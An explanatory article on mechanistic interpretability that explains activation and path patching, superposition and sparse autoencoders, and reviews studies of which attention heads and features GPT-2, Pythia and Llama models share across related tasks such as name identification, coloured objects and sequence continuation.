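# Using sparse autoencoders with circuit analysis to find what related tasks share

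## What are circuits and sparse autoencoders, and why use them together?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, but almost none of them has an obvious meaning, so they try to recover the algorithm from the numbers. Circuit analysis, one of their main methods, looks for the small part of a model that causes a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that splits the model's internal vectors into learned features, many of which a person can name. Researchers combine the two to study what related tasks have in common inside a model. For example, they can ask whether a model uses the same features to count in numbers and in months, or merely produces similar-looking answers.

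### Attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Between input and output the model keeps one vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then contributes twice. First come its attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: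 a head reads the stream at the current and earlier tokens, weights them by an attention pattern, and adds a transformed mixture to the stream at the current token. The layer's MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) stays at one position, where it passes the vector through a wide layer of neurons and adds the result back. At the end, therefore, the stream is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}$$

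Apart from a rescaling step, a single matrix turns this sum into logits. Each part only adds its own term to the sum, so an experimenter can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the computation continue.

### One patching experiment

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They looked for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver of an object, and breaks off where the receiver's name should come. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the receiver's name a higher probability than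 the giver's 99.3% of the time, and a circuit of 26 heads accounted for most of that performance.

The simplest way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means overwriting its output and checking what stops working. Wang and colleagues point out that overwriting with zeros is crude, because zero is arbitrary and later layers may depend on the component's usual average, so they used its average over a set of reference sentences instead. Even with averages, ablation damages everything the component contributes to, which can include grammar or the expectation that a name comes next. Activation patching is more selective because it changes one fact and holds the others fixed.

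TransformerLens, a software library for experiments of this sort, includes a worked case on a single pair of prompts in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. Both prompts open with "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt goes on "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is John; the corrupted prompt has John as the giver, so the right answer is Mary. The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of John minus the logit of Mary. On the clean prompt it is 4.276, which makes John about 72 times as probable as Mary. On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, and Mary is about 15 times as probable as John. (Some of the asymmetry is a quirk of the names. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that GPT-2 small gives John a fixed advantage of about one logit, which cancels when an experiment averages over swapped pairs.)

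Now the experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves every activation. Next comes a run on the corrupted prompt with one change: at a chosen layer and position, the saved clean vector replaces the corrupted one. The run continues from there, and the experimenter reads off the new logit difference, Δ. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch has closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

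The gap in this case is 7.014. A patch that raised the logit difference from −2.738 to 0.769 would score one half.

The prompts differ only at the giver's name, so a patch there before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one. The logit difference goes from −2.738 to 4.276, a recovery of 1. The same patch at the last token, "to", leaves it at −2.738, because the two runs have identical vectors there before the first layer. After the last layer, the results for the two positions are reversed, since the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token only. These results can be predicted without running anything, but the experiment is needed to find where the information moves between the positions. In the notebook's sweep over all layers and positions, the relevant information stays at the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) move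 it to the last token. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* repeats the sweep over eight prompts and finds the same pattern, with almost complete recovery at the right position.

This fits Wang and colleagues' fuller account of the circuit. Early heads mark the second mention of a name as a duplicate. Heads in the middle layers carry that mark to the last token, where it steers "name mover" heads away from the repeated name, so they copy the other name to the output.

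*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the metric, partly because it can reveal components that push against the right answer. The name circuit contains two such heads. A recovery score is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so that gap must be large enough to give a meaningful result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses the same formula and keeps only prompt pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5.

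Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests something different from copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A and B are both right. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one fixes the output, but corrupting one doesn't break it. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the opposite direction shows what is necessary to maintain it, so a component can pass one test and fail the other.

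Any patching result also depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways to corrupt the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark, and translating the sentence into Italian identifies those that register the language. The comparison leaves out whatever the two prompts share, which in the John and Mary pair includes whatever makes the model expect a name.

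### Why heads and neurons serve several purposes

After finding the components that matter, researchers want to know what each one does. Inspecting a neuron often doesn't reveal this, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Heads can also have several uses, so a head's usual role may not be its role in a particular task. An induction head normally continues a repeated sequence, so if "Michael Jordan" has already appeared, it helps predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". In the name circuit, however, Wang and colleagues found that induction heads helped signal that a name had occurred twice.

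The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The researchers trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. Sparse features, which are rarely active, can share the space at oblique angles.

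Three directions in a plane are enough to see how. (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions.) Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to represent "number", "month" and "surname". It can space them 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only "number" is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly. The first neuron takes the value 1 for a number and −0.5 for a month or a surname, so it is polysemantic even though the features themselves are distinct. When two features are active together, each distorts the reading of the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore gives two conditions for superposition, that few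 features are active at once and that some interference is tolerable.

Real transformers are under the same pressure. Elhage and colleagues observe that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. All the blocks and heads share that stream. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose by accident, from regularisation or noise in training, even though there were enough dimensions.

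### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a set that can rebuild many activations, using only a few directions for each. Some direct evidence supports the assumption that features add. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was approximately its vector for a picture containing both. They tested only about ten such examples, in a vision model.

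An SAE does the search by training. Given an activation x, an encoder computes a list c of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction $f_i$ of one feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

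$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, is the sparsity penalty. The dictionary is usually larger than the activation. In Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the models has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so a dictionary of twice that size holds 1,024 features.

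Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on a sparsity penalty to reduce the rest, but the penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature activations for each token (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged.

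The three directions from before make a small worked example. Let the activation contain "number" at strength 1 and "month" at strength 0.4, as might happen at the "5" in a date:

$$x = 1.0\,f_1 + 0.4\,f_2 = (0.80,\ 0.35)$$

Let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues do, with all biases at zero. The projections are 0.8 for "number", −0.1 for "month" and −0.7 for "surname". "Month" is present, but the stronger "number" feature pulls its reading down by 0.5 and hides it. After the ReLU, the code is c = (0.8, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.80, 0). What remains is the SAE error:

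$$\varepsilon = x - \hat{x} = (0,\ 0.35)$$

About 16% of the activation's squared length is in ε. TopK with K = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 give the same code, since the interference comes before the step where they differ. A slower search would find the exact code (1.0, 0.4, 0), but its sum is 1.4 rather than 0.8, so once λ exceeds 0.2 the incomplete code has the lower loss. Later layers of the model still receive $\hat{x} + \varepsilon$, including whatever ε contains about months, which no feature on the list accounts for.

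The features an SAE finds must be named separately. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the text on which a feature was active, then predict from that description alone how active the feature would be on other text. A feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons and the directions from standard statistical decompositions, though they had almost no advantage in the last layer. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the highest score was 0.57, for a feature whose description mixed the number 5 with personal names, and the lowest was −0.11. Other features have a much clearer meaning, such as one that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the logit of the "s" that would follow.

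### Where a cause lies and what it carries

Patching identifies the position and layer at which a difference between two prompts matters, but not what the model does with that difference. Nanda gives the example of the heads in layers 7 and 8 that move information to the last token. They might move the signal "this name is a duplicate", or they might move the name itself, with a later component excluding any earlier name that matches it. Both circuits would produce the same patching result.

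SAE features offer candidates for the content. A dictionary that contained a "repeated name" feature, active at the right token, would favour the duplicate-mark reading. By itself a feature shows only that the information is present, since a model may represent something that it does not use on a given task, so the feature needs a causal test of its own. Cunningham and colleagues adapted patching for this purpose. They ran the name task on a base sentence and on a target sentence with a different indirect object, and edited the base run by the difference in chosen features only:

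$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

Here F is the set of features to patch, $c_j$ is a feature's activation on the base sentence and $\bar{c}_j$ is its activation on the target. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, an open research model, the researchers needed to patch fewer features than principal components, the standard statistical alternative, to bring the model's predictions close to those for the target sentence. The edit leaves the base sentence's SAE error unchanged, and with the sparser dictionaries, which reconstruct less accurately, the researchers could not get as close to the target however many features they patched. Testing thousands of features one by one takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work estimates their effects from gradients, a method that Nanda named attribution patching.

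SAEs have lost some of their early reputation. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a given concept in text and at steering a model towards one. They argue that the researcher supplies the concept in both jobs, whereas SAEs are good at finding concepts that nobody specified. They cite two lines of successful work in support, but the claim is not yet established. It is relevant to comparing two tasks because the researcher has no label in advance for what the tasks might share.

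Related tasks are a good test of the combined method because they yield a prediction that can fail. Continuing "3, 4, 5" and continuing "March, April, May" both call for the next item in an ordered list. If a model has learned that abstraction once and uses it for both tasks, a single unit should matter causally in both circuits, and ablating it should damage both tasks. A shared feature is stronger evidence of this than a shared head, because the same head could carry a number feature in one task and an unrelated month feature in the other. Failing to find a shared feature is less informative, because a sparse autoencoder may split one abstraction into separate features for numbers and months, and autoencoders trained from different random starts do not learn identical sets of features.

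## What do attention heads show about related tasks?

Researchers compared the attention heads used in different tasks before they could compare the features. Two studies from 2023 found that GPT-2 models used many of the same attention heads for related tasks. Establishing what those heads passed along in each task was harder.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Two weight matrices describe a head. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ sets the attention pattern, meaning the weight $A_{ij}$ that the head at position i gives to the token at position j. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ turns what the head reads into what it writes. Leaving out biases and rescaling, the output is

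$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position j.

Researchers study a head's attention pattern by averaging it over many prompts and looking for a regularity, such as the last token attending mostly to one of the names. They can study the head's output by assuming that it attends to a single token, applying $W_{OV}$ to that token's vector and converting the result to logits. Wang and colleagues did this for names and counted how often the name itself was among the top five tokens, which they call the copy score. Their name mover heads all scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%. To compute a successor score, researchers look for the next item in a list instead of the same item.

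These measurements describe what a head tends to do, but a causal test has to show whether the model relies on it for a given task. Activation patching is such a test, though a patched head changes everything after it, so its effect on the answer may be direct or may pass through some later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. The method chooses a sender and a receiver and measures only what travels between them. With prompts A and B, which have different right answers, it takes four runs:

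1. Run A and save every activation.
2. Run B and save every activation.
3. Run B with the sender's output from A. Hold the other later heads at their saved B values, and let only the receiver recompute.
4. Run B once more with the receiver's new value in place, and read off the change in logit difference.

The search starts with the logits as the receiver and works backwards. It finds the heads that affect the logits most, then makes those heads the receivers and repeats. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through a network.

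### Names and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the circuit for indirect object identification is also used for other tasks. They compared it with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, after confirming that the indirect object identification circuit exists there too. On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

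Path patching gave similar circuits for the two tasks. In both, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads at the end copy a word from the prompt into the prediction. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 (numbered layer.head, counting from zero) are prominent movers in both. The circuits differ in the heads between these two groups. In the name task, the repeated word is the wrong answer, so inhibition heads steer the movers away from it. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is "pencil", which leads to the right answer, and three "content gatherer" heads carry it to the last token. When the researchers blocked those heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads from those layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

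Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search and counted 32 heads across the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were the three content gatherers, which were in only one circuit, and three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which were only in the other. A negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The researchers say they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and the 78% figure depends on the 2% cut-off. But it is well above the overlap they found for less similar tasks. Of the 18 components in a circuit for predicting a year later than a given one, the Colored Objects circuit shared four and the name-task circuit shared three. Of the 16 components in a circuit for recalling capital cities, four were in both. However, the researchers chose Colored Objects because its strategy already looked like that of the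 name task, so 78% may be high for related tasks in general.

On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they don't help the mover heads select the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, with half the weight on each. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and intervening on the negative mover alone raised it to 78.1%.

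This isn't a way to repair the model, because the experimenter has to know the wrong answers to aim the heads at them. The negative mover's share of the gain is unsurprising, because a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will help when pointed at the wrong answers. The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through other heads. Intervening on them reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average and roughly tripled the movers' contribution to the correct logit. The name circuit predicts both changes, so the connection from inhibition heads to movers works for colours as well as names, even though GPT-2 Medium makes little use of it for colours.

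The overlap shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL did the same job on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so different ones may rank highest for each task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a similar result for contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relation tasks returned different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common component that transferred across tasks. Little overlap between two lists of heads is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms.

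### Numerals, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose tasks that are much more alike: continuing sequences of numerals, number words or months. They put the items in short repeated phrases, such as statements that different people were born in February, March and April, and made 1,536 prompts per task for GPT-2 Small. The metric was the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item given.

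They found each circuit by iterative pruning, which starts with the whole model and removes what it can. Performance is the logit difference of the reduced model as a share of the full model's:

$$\text{performance} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{reduced}}}{\Delta_{\text{full}}}$$

The procedure ablates components one at a time, while leaving out those already removed. It keeps a component if ablating it drops performance below 80%, and otherwise removes it. For example, if the current circuit scores 85%, the procedure removes a head whose ablation lowers the score to 83% but keeps one whose ablation lowers it to 78%. It sweeps from the last layer to the first, then back up, and repeats until a full sweep removes nothing. Path patching with the same threshold then finds which connections among the remaining components matter.

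For the ablation, Lan and colleagues used average activations from prompts with scrambled sequences, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". These averages still carry the information that a number belongs there, and the metric compares two items of the same kind. Both choices cancel out whatever makes the model answer with a month rather than a numeral. The pruning therefore finds mainly the parts that handle order, which the three tasks are most likely to share.

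All three circuits contained heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. The table shows how much performance dropped when the researchers ablated each component from the pruned circuit and then from the full model.

| Component | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | detects repeated tokens of any sort | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| Head 1.5 | connects items of the same type | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
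| Head 4.4 | connects items that are in order | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| Head 7.11 | passes on the most recent items | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| Head 9.1 | promotes the next item | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |
| MLP 9 | produces the next item | full model only: 71% | 84% | 84% |

Removing head 9.1 lowers the numerals circuit's performance by 35% but the full model's by only 9%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the full model has backup routes for numerals, which pruning removed from the circuit. A head can therefore be essential to all three circuits but matter little for one of the tasks in the full model.

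The evidence for the heads' roles is uneven. To tell heads 1.5 and 4.4 apart, the researchers wrote prompts with months in order and numerals out of order. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In head 4.4, only the months, which were in order, attended to each other, which suggests that this head responds to sequence and not just to type. Head 7.11 mostly attends to the previous token, and the researchers offer more than one interpretation of what it contributes.

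Head 9.1 has the clearest output. Its successor score is 87% for numerals from 1 to 97, against an average of about 3% for all heads, and 91% for number words. It is the only head in the model that gives the next rank for a month, which it does for 31% of months, but it doesn't produce the next month. Its top outputs for "August", for example, include "eighth" and "ninth".

Lan and colleagues attribute most of the calculation to MLP 9. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after each layer as though the model ended there. In over 99% of the numeral prompts and 97% of the month prompts, the top token after MLP 8 was the last item in the prompt, and after MLP 9 it was the next item in the sequence. The same happened in 91% of the number-word prompts. Most of the exceptions were sequences whose next item is "seven" or "ten". For "seven", the right word was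 already the top token after MLP 8. For "ten", the top token after MLP 9 was "10", and it became "ten" one or two layers later. This would fit a model that calculates in some common numerical form and later converts the result into words.

The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model ablated. On the months task, the numerals circuit reached 114% of the full model's performance. The months circuit reached only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words. The months task seems to require little that the numerals circuit lacks, while the numerals task requires parts that are missing from the months circuit. The name circuit scored below zero on all three tasks, so the overlap among them isn't shared by every working circuit in GPT-2 Small. Alphabet sequences and decreasing sequences differed from the main three tasks more than they resembled them, which counts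 against the idea that the model has one general mechanism for continuing any ordered list.

### The same heads in arithmetic

Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads, has counterparts to some of these heads. Head 5.25, like 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, attends from one item to another only when the items are in order. Head 20.17 attends from the last token to the most recent item and has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.46%. Ablating it lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. A third important head, 16.0, has no clear role.

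Lan and colleagues then set the outputs of the heads in each Llama circuit, about 80 to 90 per task, to zero and tested the model on other problems. The model failed on 92 to 100% of the double-digit addition and subtraction prompts that it could complete when intact, whichever of the three sets of heads they removed. Removing 100 random heads caused failure on 20 to 33%. The model failed less often on single-digit sums, with failure rates of 46 to 92%, compared with 12 to 16% for random heads.

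Random heads are a lenient comparison because most heads in a large model matter little for any one prompt, while the pruned sets contain heads that are necessary for at least one task. Some of these may do general work, such as tracking position, that is necessary for many tasks besides arithmetic. A stricter control would remove the same 80 to 90 heads and test a task without numbers. The researchers also ablated only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17, which broke 37% of word problems about counting months forward, compared with 13% for three random heads. For example, the model then gave nine months after August as November instead of May. The researchers call the word-problem evidence relatively weak.

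### One head, different contents

It remains possible that a shared head carries different content in each task. Suppose the residual stream at "5" contains a direction r for fifth place and a direction n for that particular numeral. At "May" it contains the same r and a direction m for that particular month. A head that attends to these tokens writes

$$W_{OV}(r + n) \quad \text{for the numeral,} \qquad W_{OV}(r + m) \quad \text{for the month.}$$

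If $W_{OV}$ preserves r and discards the rest, the head outputs "fifth place" in both tasks. If $W_{OV}$ discards r, the head outputs "the numeral 5" in one task and "the month May" in the other. In either case, ablating the head removes its whole output and damages both tasks, so the ablation drops in the table would look the same.

The ranks that head 9.1 produces for months suggest that the tasks share content. But this evidence comes from putting single months through the head's weights, and it doesn't establish that MLP 9 uses the rank. The roles assigned to heads 4.4 and 7.11 are based on attention patterns, which show where a head reads from but not what information it reads there.

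Later work has found clear cases of both kinds. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted head outputs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into words. Head 16.25 gave "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. They also patched average activations into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from other prompts for the same task raised accuracy, but activations from a related task that shares some of the heads did not have the same effect.

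Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) give an example of the same content in *Talking Heads*, a follow-up on the inhibition heads of GPT-2 Small. They split each head's weight matrix into 64 parts, each of which can write along only one direction, and found that one or two parts carried most of the signal to the mover head. By moving the output along one such direction, they could make the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, whatever the names were, so the content is a position in the prompt. The same mechanism affects how well the model recalls an item from a list, and intervening on it often improved accuracy on that task by more than 20%.

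A head can also change what it responds to when only the instruction changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five open models prompts that state which links exist among three points A, B and C. One task asks whether a path runs from A to C through B, and the other asks whether A connects to C directly. Even when the facts stayed the same, the same heads influenced later components differently in the two tasks. In two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact from the one requested, and later heads shifted their response to match. To measure the change, they predicted a later head's response from an earlier head's output. A prediction fitted to the current task had 53.6% less error than one averaged over both tasks in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in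 Qwen.

In all these cases, the researchers had to examine what a head's output contained to learn what two tasks had in common. *Talking Heads* did this with a circuit that others had already explained in detail, and Yang and colleagues relied on outputs that happen to translate into words. SAE features may offer a more general way to read these outputs. Lan and colleagues left feature-level analysis of their sequence tasks to future work, while *Successor Heads* (2023) had already begun to look for features in the vectors that such heads take as input.

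## How do learned features sharpen the study of attention heads?

A successor head raises the logit of whatever item follows the one it attends to, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". *Successor Heads* describes such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. One head can do this for several kinds of list, so its inputs may encode an item's position in the same way for each kind. The researchers looked for this shared encoding by training an SAE on the vectors the head reads.

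### Features that repeat every ten numbers

They studied head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, whose successor score is eight times that of the next-best head in the model. The path they traced is short. A token's embedding passes through the first MLP block, which outputs a vector m, and the head turns m into logits:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, m$$

The matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits. Decoding m without the head gave the successor less than 1% of the time, so the step from one item to the next happens in the head.

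The researchers trained the SAE, which had 512 features, on the vectors m for the numerals from 0 to 500, plus number words, months, days and other lists. For each numeral, they removed one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result through the head. The numeral's most important feature was the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the successor. Numerals with the same last digit tended to share this feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals in a group such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 had the same most important feature. The researchers averaged these features over 100 training runs of the SAE and called the results the mod-10 features, $f_0$ to $f_9$.

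They then passed each feature through the head on its own by computing $W_U W_{OV} f_i$. The feature $f_3$, for example, produces higher logits for numerals that end in 4. They had selected the features for their effect on the head, so some effect was guaranteed, but the selection did not require this effect to repeat every ten numbers.

The researchers ran two more checks on whether the pattern came from the SAE itself. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a numeral's last digit from m, and its ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mod-10 features. Because the probe was trained with labels and the SAE without them, their agreement suggests that the vectors do contain the last digit, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The second check gives better evidence that it does. The researchers ablated single neurons in the first MLP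 block and picked the 16 with the largest effect on the head's output. Many of these neurons peaked at regular intervals along the number line, and the most common interval was ten.

### Months follow the pattern, but days do not

Numerals dominated the training data, so the researchers did not rely on the SAE's activations for months or days. They edited the vectors for those items and observed what the head did. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", for example, they computed

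$$m(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7, \qquad k = \lambda\, \bigl(m(\text{fifth}) \cdot f_5\bigr)$$

where the dot product measures how strongly $f_5$ is present. If the features encode a place in any list, the head should now favour "eighth" over the other ordinals, and it does. They chose λ by trying a range of values. A λ of 1 worked for most lists, but months needed 2.

Among edits that raised the last digit, 89% succeeded for the numerals from 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered the digit mostly failed. For instance, replacing $f_5$ with $f_3$ in "35" gave a high logit to 43 instead of a number in the low thirties. The head favours items above the successor over items below it. The mod-10 features do not show this bias, so the head must also use numerical information that they do not capture.

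The features could not steer days or letters. The linear probe, trained only on numerals, did somewhat better on other lists. It gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 items, including number words, Roman numerals, months and days. Its eight errors included Friday, Saturday, Sunday, January and December. A code based on last digits fits a list of twelve poorly, because January and November both leave a remainder of 1. When the researchers put $f_1$ through the head, it behaved like November. Days and months may also have their own codes, such as the circular features that later studies found.

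To test a broader form of sharing, the researchers learned two linear maps that split m into one part for an item's place and another for its list, much like the sum r + n in the earlier example of a shared head. Combining the place from one token with the list from another gave a vector that decoded to the right item for every held-out pair. This also worked for Roman numerals, which were new to the maps, except that the maps treated I, V and X as letters of the alphabet. But when they passed the combined vectors through the successor head, accuracy fell to 90% on the held-out pairs and 12.5% on the Roman numerals. A linear map can therefore extract a shared code that the head does not use in the same way for every list.

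Besides succession, the head helps the model complete acronyms in ordinary text, so a full account of it has to separate the different things the head writes.

### Dividing a feature among heads and source tokens

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each SAE on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector, since a feature may be spread over several heads. They took the outputs before the layer's last matrix mixes them, so each head has its own slice of the vector, and each feature's weights divide into the same slices.

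At the current position t, the output $z^k$ of head k is an attention-weighted sum over source tokens, as before, with weights $A^k_{tj}$. At this stage it uses only $W_V^k$, the first half of the head's output-value matrix. The SAE's encoder has a weight vector $w_i$ for feature i, with a slice $w_i^k$ for each head. Leaving out biases, the feature's value before the ReLU is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_i^k \cdot z^k = \sum_k \sum_{j \le t} A^k_{tj}\; \bigl(w_i^k \cdot W_V^k x_j\bigr)$$

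Each term belongs to one head and one source token. Summing over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing over heads gives each token's contribution. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

The attention weights depend non-linearly on the residual stream, through a product of two projections and a softmax. But if the experimenter treats the observed weights and the rescaling before the layer as constants, the rest of the computation is just multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. Suppose one head assigns a weight of 0.8 to "board" and 0.2 to another token, and the terms in brackets are 3 and −1. The contributions are 2.4 and −0.2, so the feature's value is 2.2. Doubling the vector at "board" would double its contribution to 4.8 if the attention weight stayed at 0.8. In a real run the weight would probably change, and the method doesn't explain why the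 head assigned that weight.

A second measure uses only the SAE's weights. It takes the slice of a feature's decoder direction that belongs to one head and divides its length by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert f_i^k \rVert}{\sum_l \lVert f_i^l \rVert}$$

This gives a head's usual share in writing a feature, while direct feature attribution gives its contribution on one particular token.

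Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and for single layers of two other models, the larger of which was Gemma-2B. They judged about 80% of a sample of the GPT-2 features to be interpretable, based on 30 features per layer. Three families appeared in every model:

- Induction features are active when a repeated sequence predicts a particular next token. One is active on a word that came before "board" earlier in the text.
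- Local context features follow the immediate surroundings, such as whether the current sentence is a question.
- High-level context features follow the subject of a text, such as pets.

The "board" feature was highly specific at strong activations and less so at weak ones. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They checked these by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another repeated sequence was a better guide.

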